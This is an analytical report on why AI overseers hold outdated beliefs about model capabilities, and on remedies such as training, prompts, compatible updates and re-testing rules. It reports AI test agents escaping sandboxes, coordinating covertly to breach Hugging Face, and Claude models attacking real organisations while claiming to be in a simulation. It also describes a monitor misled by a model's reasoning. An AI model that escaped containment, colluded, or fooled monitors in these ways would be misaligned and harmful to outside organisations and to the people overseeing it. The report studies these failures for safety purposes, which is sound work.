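The main attack took place between 11 and 13 July, more than six weeks after the first of these signs and two weeks after the second. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the record as a series of missed warnings. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that they "should have".

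The responders on 27 June had seen the agents do things that the sandbox was meant to prevent. OpenAI does not explain why they let the run continue. They may have believed that the agents could not get any further, which would be a stale capability belief. They may also have thought that odd behaviour was normal in a hacking test, or had no clear rule for when to stop one. Any of these could have led to the same decision, so the decision is weak evidence about what they believed.

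The evidence that a wrong belief was a cause is stronger for 5 July. The people leading the response that day had the authority to act, since they took a service offline within hours. They also had six days before the main attack began. But they did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant, although an internal team had seen it in May and on-call staff had traced it in June.

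Their repairs would have been reasonable if the agents had found a single route by luck. But by 8 July, agents had found a different route to the internet and built a new message board. Anyone who knew what the agents had been doing since May would have had good reason to expect this and to keep the tests switched off. A correct belief about the agents would have had to lead to a longer stop, because another round of repairs might well have failed too.

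OpenAI also had automated monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI had improved those monitors using the behaviour it found in this incident. To prevent the breach, the staff who received the alert would also have had to decide differently from those who received one on 27 June.

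Most of this timeline relies on OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues focused on 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the earlier events in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. They did not see the technical report before its release. Their findings support OpenAI's account of what the agents did during the attack, but not of who at the company knew what in May and June.

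### Whether OpenAI's belief was stale

In an early diagnosis reported in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, said that OpenAI had mistakenly relied on a static assessment of the model's intent, made at the start of the test with too little context. New risks can arise during a long task as the AI acquires new capabilities. Alabi therefore wanted each change to prompt a reassessment of what the model could do, which tools it could use and whether it should continue.

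The day after OpenAI's first disclosure, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that nobody should have been surprised that the models could carry out such an attack. Several independent benchmarks had already shown that leading models could find flaws in real software and combine them to break into realistic systems. AISI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a simulated company network, in attacks that would take human experts several working days. AISI had also described a model that was accidentally given an impossible hacking task and tried to get into the testing infrastructure instead. Epoch AI conceded that the exact details of the Hugging Face attack would have been hard to predict.

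These results existed before the event, though hindsight can make them look clearer than they were. Some people at OpenAI also seem to have understood the danger. The Stack reports that in a public talk on sandbox design on 1 July, OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj warned that a model might try to take control of its host system out of an overzealous wish to help. A Financial Times extract in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race* describes testing and security staff as "unsurprised", though "freaked out". Some of the newspaper's unnamed sources also said that OpenAI had been warned of a breakaway hacking incident after earlier tests.

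Alabi and Epoch AI were partly discussing different things. Alabi's criticism starts from the model's intent, or propensity, while Epoch AI's is about capability. A designer who knew exactly how well the models could hack might still have built a weak sandbox if she thought they would stick to the task. Epoch AI treated the model's choice to attack a real company as a separate and very important part of the incident.

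OpenAI later found that the models' propensity to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. An engineer who knew the models mainly as products might therefore have had a fair idea of how they behave in that setting but a badly wrong idea of how they would behave in this test. Task difficulty also mattered. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

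OpenAI was probably most wrong about what the agents could do together. Benchmarks usually score each run separately, and OpenAI had meant these runs to be independent. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. OpenAI's technical report lists unexpected coordination among the causes of the incident. Even a thorough test of one agent would have led OpenAI to underestimate what 700 agents could do when they shared their discoveries.

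The evidence points to two failures. The belief that a single model could break out of an ordinary sandbox was correct and available, but it did not influence the design of this sandbox enough. In its first statement, OpenAI wrote that the incident implied that "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings", which hints at why. People who regard a test result as theoretical can know the score without changing a safeguard. The belief that separate agents would stay separate was wrong, and by late May OpenAI had evidence against it that did not reach the people who needed it.

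Re-testing would have helped more with the second failure than the first. Alabi's proposal would have prompted somebody to reconsider the test when agents began to communicate. But an organisation that does not apply a good result it already has may not apply a newer one either. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that, after the attack, AI safety experts noted that OpenAI's models now appeared to have crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Moving a model into a higher category helps only if someone then checks the sandboxes it runs in.

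### Precautions that did not depend on the belief

Several security practitioners thought the argument about capabilities was irrelevant because OpenAI should have had better protection regardless. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents did not need a live connection to the service that supplied their software. He said people or other agents could have fetched the software and given the test agents read-only access to it. He also asked why OpenAI had not made outgoing connections impossible, which he described as standard practice in high-security tests.

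Srinivas Mukkamala, chief executive of the security company Securin, made a similar complaint in *OpenAI model breaches Hugging Face in unprecedented incident* (Salivio, 2026). He thought the label "sandbox" had replaced checks on where data could go and what the agents could access with their passwords. In the same article, Garrett Gross of the security company Portnox blamed identity and access. Agents often work through borrowed accounts, which makes it hard to tell which agent did what or to shut off just one. Newstex's *From simulation to reality* describes some experts' assessments of OpenAI's safeguards as "withering".

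These comments date mostly from the first days after the disclosure, and some do not fit what OpenAI published later. Keirstead thought nobody was monitoring the environment, but OpenAI's security tools had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July. Mukkamala said OpenAI had never tested its isolation against an autonomous attacker. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox, but does not say how. Some of the critics also work for companies that sell security products. But the technical report supports their main point. Many test runs shared one set of login details for the internal service, and agents with unrelated tasks used that service to exchange messages.

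As with the storage company's reviews, a wrong estimate of the risk matters only if it changes the decision. A break-out could do so much harm, compared with the burden of stricter isolation, that even an engineer who badly underestimated its likelihood might have had reason to isolate the system more strictly. If OpenAI's staff were in that position, they failed to act on what they already believed, and they did not need a more accurate estimate to justify the precaution.

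The capability belief is still relevant. OpenAI had allowed the connection because some work needed outside software, and it weighed that need against the threat as it understood it. An overseer who expects an agent to find one known weakness will close that weakness, while one who expects hundreds of agents to find new ones will remove the connection, as OpenAI did on 20 July. The practitioners are probably right that ordinary precautions would have made the attack much harder, but they are less certain to have stopped agents that kept finding flaws nobody knew about.

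### An open connection at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026). Claude models had been given fictional targets to attack and had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, had noticed.

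This was a false belief about the environment. Anthropic knew that Claude could attack computer systems, since it was running the tests to measure that skill. Claude needed no unexpected ability to reach the internet, because the connection was open. Anthropic says Claude used only basic techniques against the organisations. Even a perfect estimate of Claude's hacking skill would not have revealed that the machines were online.

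Anthropic would almost certainly have prevented the incidents if it had known about the internet connection. When it found signs of internet access on 23 July, it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It had the authority to do so earlier, and the evidence was in its own records. The earliest known incident was in January 2026, six months before the search. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person or monitor reading the logs as they came in would have had time to intervene. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or watching the logs live, would have helped expose the problem sooner.

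A mistaken view of the danger may explain why nobody checked the connection more carefully. Anthropic wrote that a test containing only fictional scenarios can appear low-risk because nothing in it is real, and that this thinking has to change as models advance. An unchecked connection matters more when the agent could do more if it got out. But checking whether a machine is online takes little effort, and would have been worth doing even with a much weaker model.

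Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. AISI knew the model had this access, so the explanation has to lie elsewhere, for instance in what AISI expected the model to do with it.

### A search that missed a set of records

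Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. To choose them quickly, it relied on an AI agent to search its records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, staff found another set of runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, the one from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it in September.

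The July account gave the wrong number of incidents because the review covered only 141,006 selected transcripts and could not find incidents in the rest. The tests had gone wrong for the same kind of reason, since Anthropic did not know which machines were online. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

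The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. A Claude model reviewing a transcript might also overlook the same things as the Claude model that produced it.

### What Claude took to be real

Anthropic also changed its mind about what Claude had believed. In July, it described the incidents as mainly operational failures, in which Claude attacked real systems because it thought they were part of the exercise. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had said. After studying three of the incidents in more depth, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to complete a task.

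Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, though in most reruns it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation while it published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. In reruns, clearer signs that the setting was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

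If Mythos 5 had simply believed its prompt, better evidence should have changed its behaviour sooner. Anthropic was therefore wrong about the model's propensity as well as the connection, and its checks before release had not revealed a problem this severe. Closing the connection would have prevented even a reckless model from harming an outside organisation. A more cautious model might have stopped early despite the open connection, but Anthropic would have been relying on its caution without knowing it.

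The false statement in the prompt could also have misled an automated overseer. Anthropic later ran the Mythos 5 transcript through a monitor designed to catch sabotage and unusually reckless actions. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated and the activity permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

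## Ways to correct people's beliefs and how well they work

Anthropic could correct its monitor by hiding Mythos 5's written reasoning from it, but nobody can edit a person's beliefs so directly. According to research reviewed in *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), people who get little feedback about an AI tend to fall back on rules of thumb that make them rely on it too much or too little. A company that wants its overseers to keep up with a changing system can tell them what the system does, show them evidence while they work, or design updates that contradict fewer of their beliefs. It can also leave a mistaken belief uncorrected and account for it when using the overseer's judgements.

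A remedy might improve people's understanding without changing what they do, or make them more confident without making them more accurate.

### Manuals, training and notices

Manuals are the usual way to tell drivers what a car can do, but many drivers do not read them. In *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) tested whether online video training would help. Only 28% of their participants said they had read their own car's entire manual.

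The University of Southampton trial compared 96 drivers in 48 matched pairs. One driver in each pair read a nine-page manual for a car that could drive itself on suitable roads. The other read the manual and then watched 20 clips of real roads, decided after each whether it would be safe to switch the automation on, and received the right answer with an explanation. Before and after training, all the drivers took a test of 20 similar clips without feedback. The video group's average score rose from 9.8 to 17.8 out of 20, and the manual-only group's rose from 11.1 to 13.9.

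That is a large difference, but 17 of the 20 clips in each test showed conditions in which the driver should leave the automation off, so someone who always answered "no" would have scored 17. The trained drivers may have become more cautious in general, as well as better at telling good conditions from bad. They did learn some specifics. After training, 39 of the 48 mentioned faded lane markings as a reason not to use the automation, compared with 24 of the 48 who had only the manual.

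Merriman and colleagues gave the drivers the second test after a five-minute break and did not test them again later or watch them drive. The trial therefore shows that video training improved test answers within one session, but not that it changed what drivers did on the road.

Trust in automation fell by similar amounts in both groups. Less trust may make a driver more careful, or may stop her from using automation that works. The effect could be worse in AI oversight. If the storage company's engineer watched 17 clips of agents failing and 3 of agents succeeding, she might become even surer that her own agent could not find another login. To correct an underestimate, her training would need to show her what the agent can do that people don't expect.

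Giving people extra information while a system is running may add little to their initial training. In *Role of System Status Information in the Development of Trust*, Manser, Campbell and colleagues had 48 people watch a training video about two automated driving systems and then take four simulated drives of about 15 minutes each. Half saw an icon that stayed green while the automation was on. For the other half, the icon also turned yellow and flashed, with two beeps, when the system had difficulty, for example with faded lane markings or a motorcycle ahead.

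Average scores on a test of understanding rose from 43.5% to 60.7% after the video, although taking the same test twice may explain some of the rise. The extra warnings made no significant difference to understanding or trust. They may have been hard to learn from because the same yellow icon came before different behaviour in the two systems. After it appeared, the car with the less capable system wobbled in its lane or drove too close to the motorcycle, while the car with the more capable system carried on normally. The session took about two hours, and people might have learned more from the warnings over several weeks.

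People can also learn about a system from its name. In *Supporting Users' Understanding of Driving Automation Systems*, Czupi and Shi (2025) showed 37 staff of a German transport research institute videos of seven driving systems. One group saw descriptive names, such as "Automated Mode", and short reminders of the driver's duties. The other saw marketing-style names, such as "Ultimate Pilot", without reminders. The first group answered 73% of questions about their own role correctly, compared with 50% in the second. Six of the 19 people in the first group could rank the names by level of automation, but none of the 18 in the second could.

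The descriptive names were in German and most of the others in English, so language may have contributed to the difference. The reminders may have contributed too. The groups did not differ significantly on which side activities they thought the driver could safely do, such as taking a nap. Czupi and Shi asked their questions straight after each video. Still, using a descriptive name takes very little effort. An AI provider could at least change a model's name whenever its abilities change substantially, which DeepSeek did not do when it put ten releases behind one alias.

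AI providers mostly tell customers about changes through notices. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research in which people often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites a study in which telling users only that a model had been updated helped repair their trust after a failure. But this may make users' beliefs less accurate if the update did not fix the fault, and it does not inform them of new abilities.

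People sometimes notice changes in an AI product without being told about them. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) mentions users who discussed apparent changes in GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, and a backlash when the companion chatbot Replika began to converse differently. These users saw the product's output all day, but the storage company's engineer has no chance to notice that her agent can borrow logins until it runs into a permission error.

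A notice describing the new ability would correct the overseer's belief before the agent used that ability, which few other remedies can do. Bansal and colleagues doubt that developers can usually be so specific. An update can change a model's behaviour in many unrelated places, and developers often cannot summarise the changes in a form that people can understand. If updates were frequent, experts would also have to keep relearning a tool that is supposed to save them time.

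### Displays and prompts

A display can give people information when they need it, in case they forget what they have read. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested whether such a display is enough. Participants flew a simulated drone over a road and looked for potholes at a series of checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they could let the drone inspect the road automatically or examine the picture themselves. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the drone's reliability fell from 90% to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the drop, and the researchers had told participants that bad weather could affect the drone and that people averaged 75% when inspecting by hand.

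People in four of the five groups also received a prompt when the software classified them as trusting the drone too much. This happened if they chose automatic inspection while the drone was less reliable than a human, and had made the same choice at at least one of the two previous checkpoints. The prompt was a red warning sign, a falling tone, a picture of the drone with cartoon eyes, or the words "This choice might not be a good idea."

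| Prompt | Inspected by hand, good weather | Inspected by hand, bad weather | Correct reports, bad weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |
| Written warning | 17% | 63% | 72% |

Without a prompt, people hardly changed their behaviour, despite the thunder, the poor visibility and the indicator. Only the written warning led to significantly more inspection by hand than no prompt. Okamura and Yamada suggest that the warning worked best because it referred to the choice the person was making, while the other prompts gave only a general alarm.

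The differences in the share of correct reports were not statistically significant, but they are about as large as the change in behaviour would predict. In bad weather, people were right 86% of the time when they inspected by hand. If they were right 50% of the time otherwise, someone who inspected by hand 22% of the time should be right in about 58% of cases (0.22 × 86% + 0.78 × 50%), and someone who did so 63% of the time should be right in about 73%. A larger trial would probably have found a statistically significant gain.

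The prompts changed what people did, but people may have obeyed the warning without changing their minds about the drone. The share of the written-warning group who triggered the prompt fell from 45% at the tenth checkpoint to 7% at the fifteenth, which suggests that some had learned. However, most of that fall came at the last checkpoint, and the flight lasted at most eight and a half minutes. The results also exclude 78 of the 194 participants because they steered the drone off course and ran out of time.

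Prompts that appear only when needed also spare people from having to watch a display all the time. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a later method, Pred-RC, that decides when to show a machine's confidence by predicting how showing it will affect the person's reliance on the machine. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people rate their trust from 0 to 10 after each decision. This is more direct than guessing trust from behaviour, but an overseer who reviews hundreds of actions a day would soon tire of it.

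Okamura and Yamada designed their method to detect both too much and too little trust, but tested it only on people who trusted the drone too much. A prompt could plausibly also help someone who underestimates an AI agent. If the storage company knew that its upgraded agent could use other logins, its software could display a warning whenever an engineer tried to let the agent delete files without approval. She would see the warning while she could still choose a different setting, and wouldn't have to remember a notice from three weeks ago.

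### Updates that preserve what users have learned

Developers can also reduce how much users have to relearn. Suppose an old model is right on 80 of 100 cases and a new one on 90, but the new one is right on only 72 of the original 80. The update's compatibility, as Bansal and colleagues define it, is 72/80, or 0.9. Eight of the new model's ten errors are on cases where a user had good reason to trust the old one. The new model also gets 18 cases right that the old one got wrong, but a user who has learned to ignore advice on those cases will not benefit until she changes her mind.

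The payoffs in the online game that Bansal and colleagues ran show how much such errors can cost. Players earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer from the AI, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing when they checked for themselves. A player who knows exactly where an 80% accurate AI fails will earn $3.20 per 100 objects. In the worst case, an update to 85% accuracy puts all 15 errors among the 80 objects on which she trusts the AI. If she keeps playing the same way, she will accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones and earn 20 cents, less than the $1 a newcomer would earn by accepting every answer.

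A compatible update, by contrast, improved teams' results in the experiment. For example, an AI that used to fail on blue squares might now fail only on small blue squares. Players who missed the improvement would do no worse than before, and those who noticed it could accept more of the AI's answers.

Ordinary training does not aim for compatibility. It minimises a loss, *L*, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the right answer. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors:

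*L*c = *L* + λ*D*

Here *D* equals the ordinary loss on cases that the old model got right and zero on all others, and λ sets the extra weight on those cases. If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the ordinary loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. With λ = 2, the total stays at 0.51 if the old model was wrong on that case, but rises to about 1.53 if it was right. Training therefore favors keeping the old model's successes over adding new ones.

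They tried this on their predictors of reoffending, loan default and hospital deaths. Raising λ made updates more compatible but less accurate overall. The first gains in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, while later ones reduced it much more. They also tried penalties that made the new model imitate the old one's probabilities, but these did worse because the old model's probabilities were less reliable. They did not test the retrained models with people, so the benefit to users is inferred from the game.

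When an update makes an AI worse on some cases, the effect on each doctor depends on how often they see those cases. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a specialist in facial moles, who might find an AI less useful after an update that made it better at judging skin moles overall. They therefore gave extra weight to the kinds of case each user usually sees, trying several versions of the training objective and choosing the one that worked best for that user on past data.

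This improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 20% on average, but results varied widely. In one test on ten students' records, the trade-off improved by more than 300% for one user, while for five others it improved by less than 8% or got slightly worse. Martinez and colleagues also used only stored data, and they personalised the model to the cases a user met, not to what the user believed, so a doctor who has never trusted the AI on facial moles gains little from a promise that it will not get worse on them.

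More recent work deals with language models. *FlipGuard* (2024) tries to prevent new errors when a developer trains a model on people's preferences, and *MUSCLE* (2024) aims to make new models compatible with old ones. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for warning signs that would identify new errors as they happen. In one of their examples, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey.

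One study compared old and new versions of open-weight models on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. The new model's confidence was the best warning sign of new errors on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, comparing the probability each version assigned to the same answer often helped. No sign worked best on every task, and combining several rarely beat the best single one. The study also demonstrated a system that sends risky questions back to the old model. Some of the programming results rest on as few as ten new errors per update, and the method needs access to both models' internal workings, which customers of a closed model do not have.

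All these methods protect users from relying on an ability that the new version has lost, but they don't help someone who underestimates the new version. If the storage agent can still do everything it could before and can now also borrow logins, its compatibility is a perfect 1. The engineer would see no new errors and might conclude that nothing important had changed. She would learn more from how often the new version succeeds where the old one failed, which is 18 out of 20 in the example above.

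### Interpreting feedback from mistaken evaluators

A developer may be unable to correct an evaluator's belief in time, or the evaluator may lack the skill to judge what an AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to use the evaluator's feedback anyway. Many AI models are trained on people's ratings, which makes highly rated behaviour more likely. In a 2017 experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave good ratings when the hand was only between the ball and the camera, so the robot earned rewards for appearing to grasp the ball.

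Lang and Forré want training to credit a good rating to what the evaluator believed she saw. They treat her rating as a sum over features of the behaviour:

rating = *b*₁*v*₁ + *b*₂*v*₂ + …

Each *b* is how strongly she believes a feature is present, and each *v* is how much she values it. If the developer knows what she believed, it can work out her values from enough ratings. It can then calculate the behaviour's true worth by replacing each *b* with how strongly the feature was actually present.

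Suppose the overseer gives 10 to a video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball, and 7 to one in which she believes it also knocked over a cup. She evidently values a grasp at 10 and a fallen cup at −3. If the hand never touched the ball in the first video, its behaviour is worth 0 by her own values, even though she rated it 10. But if she had believed that every video showed both a grasp and a fallen cup, and had rated them all 7, her ratings would fit values of 12 and −5 just as well as 10 and −3. Her ratings have to cover enough different combinations of features to show how much she values each one.

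The rater does not have to be right about every video, but she must sometimes recognise each kind of problem. If she never notices an agent using someone else's login, her ratings cannot show how much she would mind it.

Nobody can list all of an evaluator's beliefs, so Lang and Forré suggest using AI models to represent them. A capable model would represent what really happened, and the same model, instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, might represent what the evaluator believed. An earlier, less capable version of the model might also represent the evaluator's beliefs, since it might have some of the same blind spots. They call this step the most speculative part of their proposal. They did no experiments, and it is unclear whether telling a model to think like a person would change its internal workings in the right way.

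Their method concerns beliefs about what an AI did, which can depend on beliefs about what it can do. The storage company's engineer believes that her agent cannot use other logins, so when she sees a successful deletion in the log, she may assume that somebody authorised it and rate it as good work. The method would stop that rating from teaching the agent to borrow logins, but it would not correct her belief about what the agent can do or lead her to require approval for the next deletion.

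It also assumes that the company has a model that can determine what the agent really did. In this case, the company would do better to use that model to inform the engineer. Lang and Forré are mainly concerned with AI whose work people cannot evaluate even with the evidence in front of them, such as a proof too difficult for the evaluator to check. An explanation might not help that evaluator, but a way of interpreting her ratings could.

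### When nobody knows the true capability

Most of these remedies require someone who knows more about the system than the person being corrected. Merriman and colleagues could mark the drivers' answers because they had decided in advance which roads suited the car. If an AI provider underestimates its own model, its training course will teach every customer to underestimate it too, and may make them more confident that they are right.

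Prompts can make people's decisions worse when the software's estimate of reliability is out of date. Okamura and Yamada knew the drone's reliability because they had set it themselves. Suppose instead that the software's estimate had stayed at 90% after the storm. If a person inspected the road by hand and was right 86% of the time, the software would class her as trusting the drone too little and prompt her to use it, even though the drone was right only 50% of the time. Similarly, software with an outdated record that the storage agent could not use other logins might tell a suspicious engineer that she was requiring too many approvals.

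Compatibility scores require a set of cases with known right answers. A developer can score thousands of exam questions, but cannot include an ability that nobody has thought to test. Belief modelling has the same weakness if the capable model fails to identify what the agent did.

Comparing versions requires less knowledge. Sheng and Lu found that some differences between an old and a new model helped predict new errors even without first selecting the questions the old model had got right. A company can likewise give both versions of an agent the same jobs and compare what they do, without first deciding what the new one can do. If one version stops at a permission error and the other opens a configuration file, an engineer can investigate that difference, but she will see it only if one of the jobs involves a permission error.

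A provider that has not tested an update could still publish a notice saying which parts of the system it changed and which abilities it has not measured since. This would not tell the engineer what her agent can do, but it would give her a reason to doubt her current beliefs about it. None of these trials tested such a notice, so it is not known whether one would lead people to tighten safeguards.

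## Re-testing after a change and keeping a safety margin

When an engineer learns that nobody has tested an update, she has to find out what changed, and she needs safeguards that will work until she does.

### Detecting a change

The simplest check is to run a fixed set of tasks on every version, with the same tools, instructions and budget. The number of tasks she needs depends on how small a change she wants to catch. If the old version succeeds at a rate *p*₁ and the new one at *p*₂, the usual formula for the number of tasks per version is:

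*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For success rates of 60% and 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350 tasks.

| Old success rate | New success rate | Tasks per version |
|---|---|---|
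| 60% | 80% | about 80 |
| 60% | 70% | about 350 |
| 60% | 65% | about 1,470 |

With only 100 tasks per version, she would have about a 32% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70%. If she then reported "no significant change", she would probably be presenting a stale belief as current.

The formula assumes that each version gets its own random sample of tasks. She usually needs fewer tasks if she gives both versions the same ones, because she can see exactly where they differ. If only the new version completes 15% of the tasks and only the old version completes another 5%, about 150 tasks are enough. She could also allow false alarms in 20% of comparisons, which cuts the 350 tasks to about 200. That is worthwhile if a false alarm takes up an afternoon and a missed change could mean losing the customer records.

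An entirely new ability, such as using another login, is easier to establish, because one genuine success is enough. If the new agent succeeds 5% of the time, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one success in 59 independent attempts.

Fixed tests become less useful as models improve. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but could not get one and concluded that it would need more hard tasks. A set of 38 is also small for comparing versions. If one version succeeded on 60% of the tasks, the next would have to succeed on about 87% for the engineer to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

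METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the same problem in Anthropic's own assessment from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic judged the model's capability mainly from a survey of 16 staff. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

The engineer can also compare how the two versions handle ordinary jobs. Suppose she gives each version 500 jobs, and the old version never opens a configuration file while the new one does so in 6 of its 500 jobs. If both versions were equally likely to open one, all six cases would come from the new version only 1 time in 64, so the update has probably changed the agent. The more features she compares this way, the more likely a false alarm becomes. With 20 independent features and a 5% false alarm rate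 for each, an unchanged agent would set off at least one alarm 64% of the time.

The engineer can also test her own beliefs by writing down predictions before she sees the results. Suppose she lists ten unrelated things the new agent might do and gives each a 10% chance. If her estimates are right, she should expect about one to happen, and the chance of four or more is about 1%. If four do happen, she has either been very unlucky or underestimated the agent.

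The Brier score measures such errors as the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Her score is 0.33, but if her beliefs were right, she should have expected about 0.09. A colleague who gave each item a 40% chance scores 0.24. Four surprises in the same direction also give her a reason to raise her estimates of AI abilities she has not tested.

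### When a new assessment is due

Running the same tasks again takes little effort compared with a full assessment, in which experts try to bring out everything a model can do. Companies and lawmakers have tied full assessments to the calendar, the computing power used in training, a measured jump in capability, and incidents.

At first, companies favoured computing power as the measure for deciding when to re-test. Anthropic's original policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in "effective" computing, a measure that also counts better algorithms. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework called for them at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's first framework aimed for every sixfold increase. A company knows how much computing it is about to use, so it can plan its tests in advance. But an agent can also become more capable through a new tool or a longer time limit, without further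 training. Computing power now matters more for deciding whom a rule covers than for deciding when to re-test. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on the largest companies.

The table compares that law with the EU code of practice and three company policies: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

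| Rule | By time | By change or incident | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | Covered if Anthropic judges their risks significantly greater than those already reported, and always if used for large-scale, fully autonomous research |
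| OpenAI | No fixed interval | New frontier model, major change in deployment, or unexpectedly large gain from a small update | Covers agents that substantially advance the frontier |
| Google DeepMind | Regular tests, no fixed interval | A test result that reaches an alert threshold | Covers large-scale internal use for some of the most serious risks |
| EU code | Every six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions | Material change in capabilities, tools or use, or a serious incident | Covers development before release, but less clearly models a company never sells |
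| SB 53 | Yearly review of the safety framework, and summaries of internal risk every three months unless agreed otherwise | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Large developers must assess the risks of internal use |

Several of these triggers depend on the belief they are supposed to correct. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. If Anthropic underestimates the model, it will not make that determination, so the 30-day period will never begin. A calendar trigger does not depend on anyone's beliefs, though a model can change the day after its assessment.

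Anthropic has also found that a fixed schedule can put its testers under time pressure. Its first policy required tests every three months. One round finished three days late because teams were refining their elicitation, and the company then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work (Anthropic, 2026). Some of its tests had still lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

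If a developer waits for an incident before acting, something has already gone wrong. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its work and tightened its controls. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI also planned to revise its framework. A smaller incident would have been a better trigger. A rule to stop a test whenever there is unexplained network access, and resume only once somebody has explained it, would have applied on 27 June, two weeks before the main attack.

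Assessments tied to public release come too late for models that a company already uses itself. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered an internal model, Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and explained how they monitored them. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR wrote that, for risks from misaligned AI, periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising than assessments of one model at its release.

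Companies do not always want binding rules here. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that a framework supplementing the company's main policy has no binding provisions on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

### Agreeing on the test before the change

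The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies that make medical AI, such as software for reading scans, submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their applications. The plan lists the changes the company intends to make, the tests and pass marks for each, and the likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new review.

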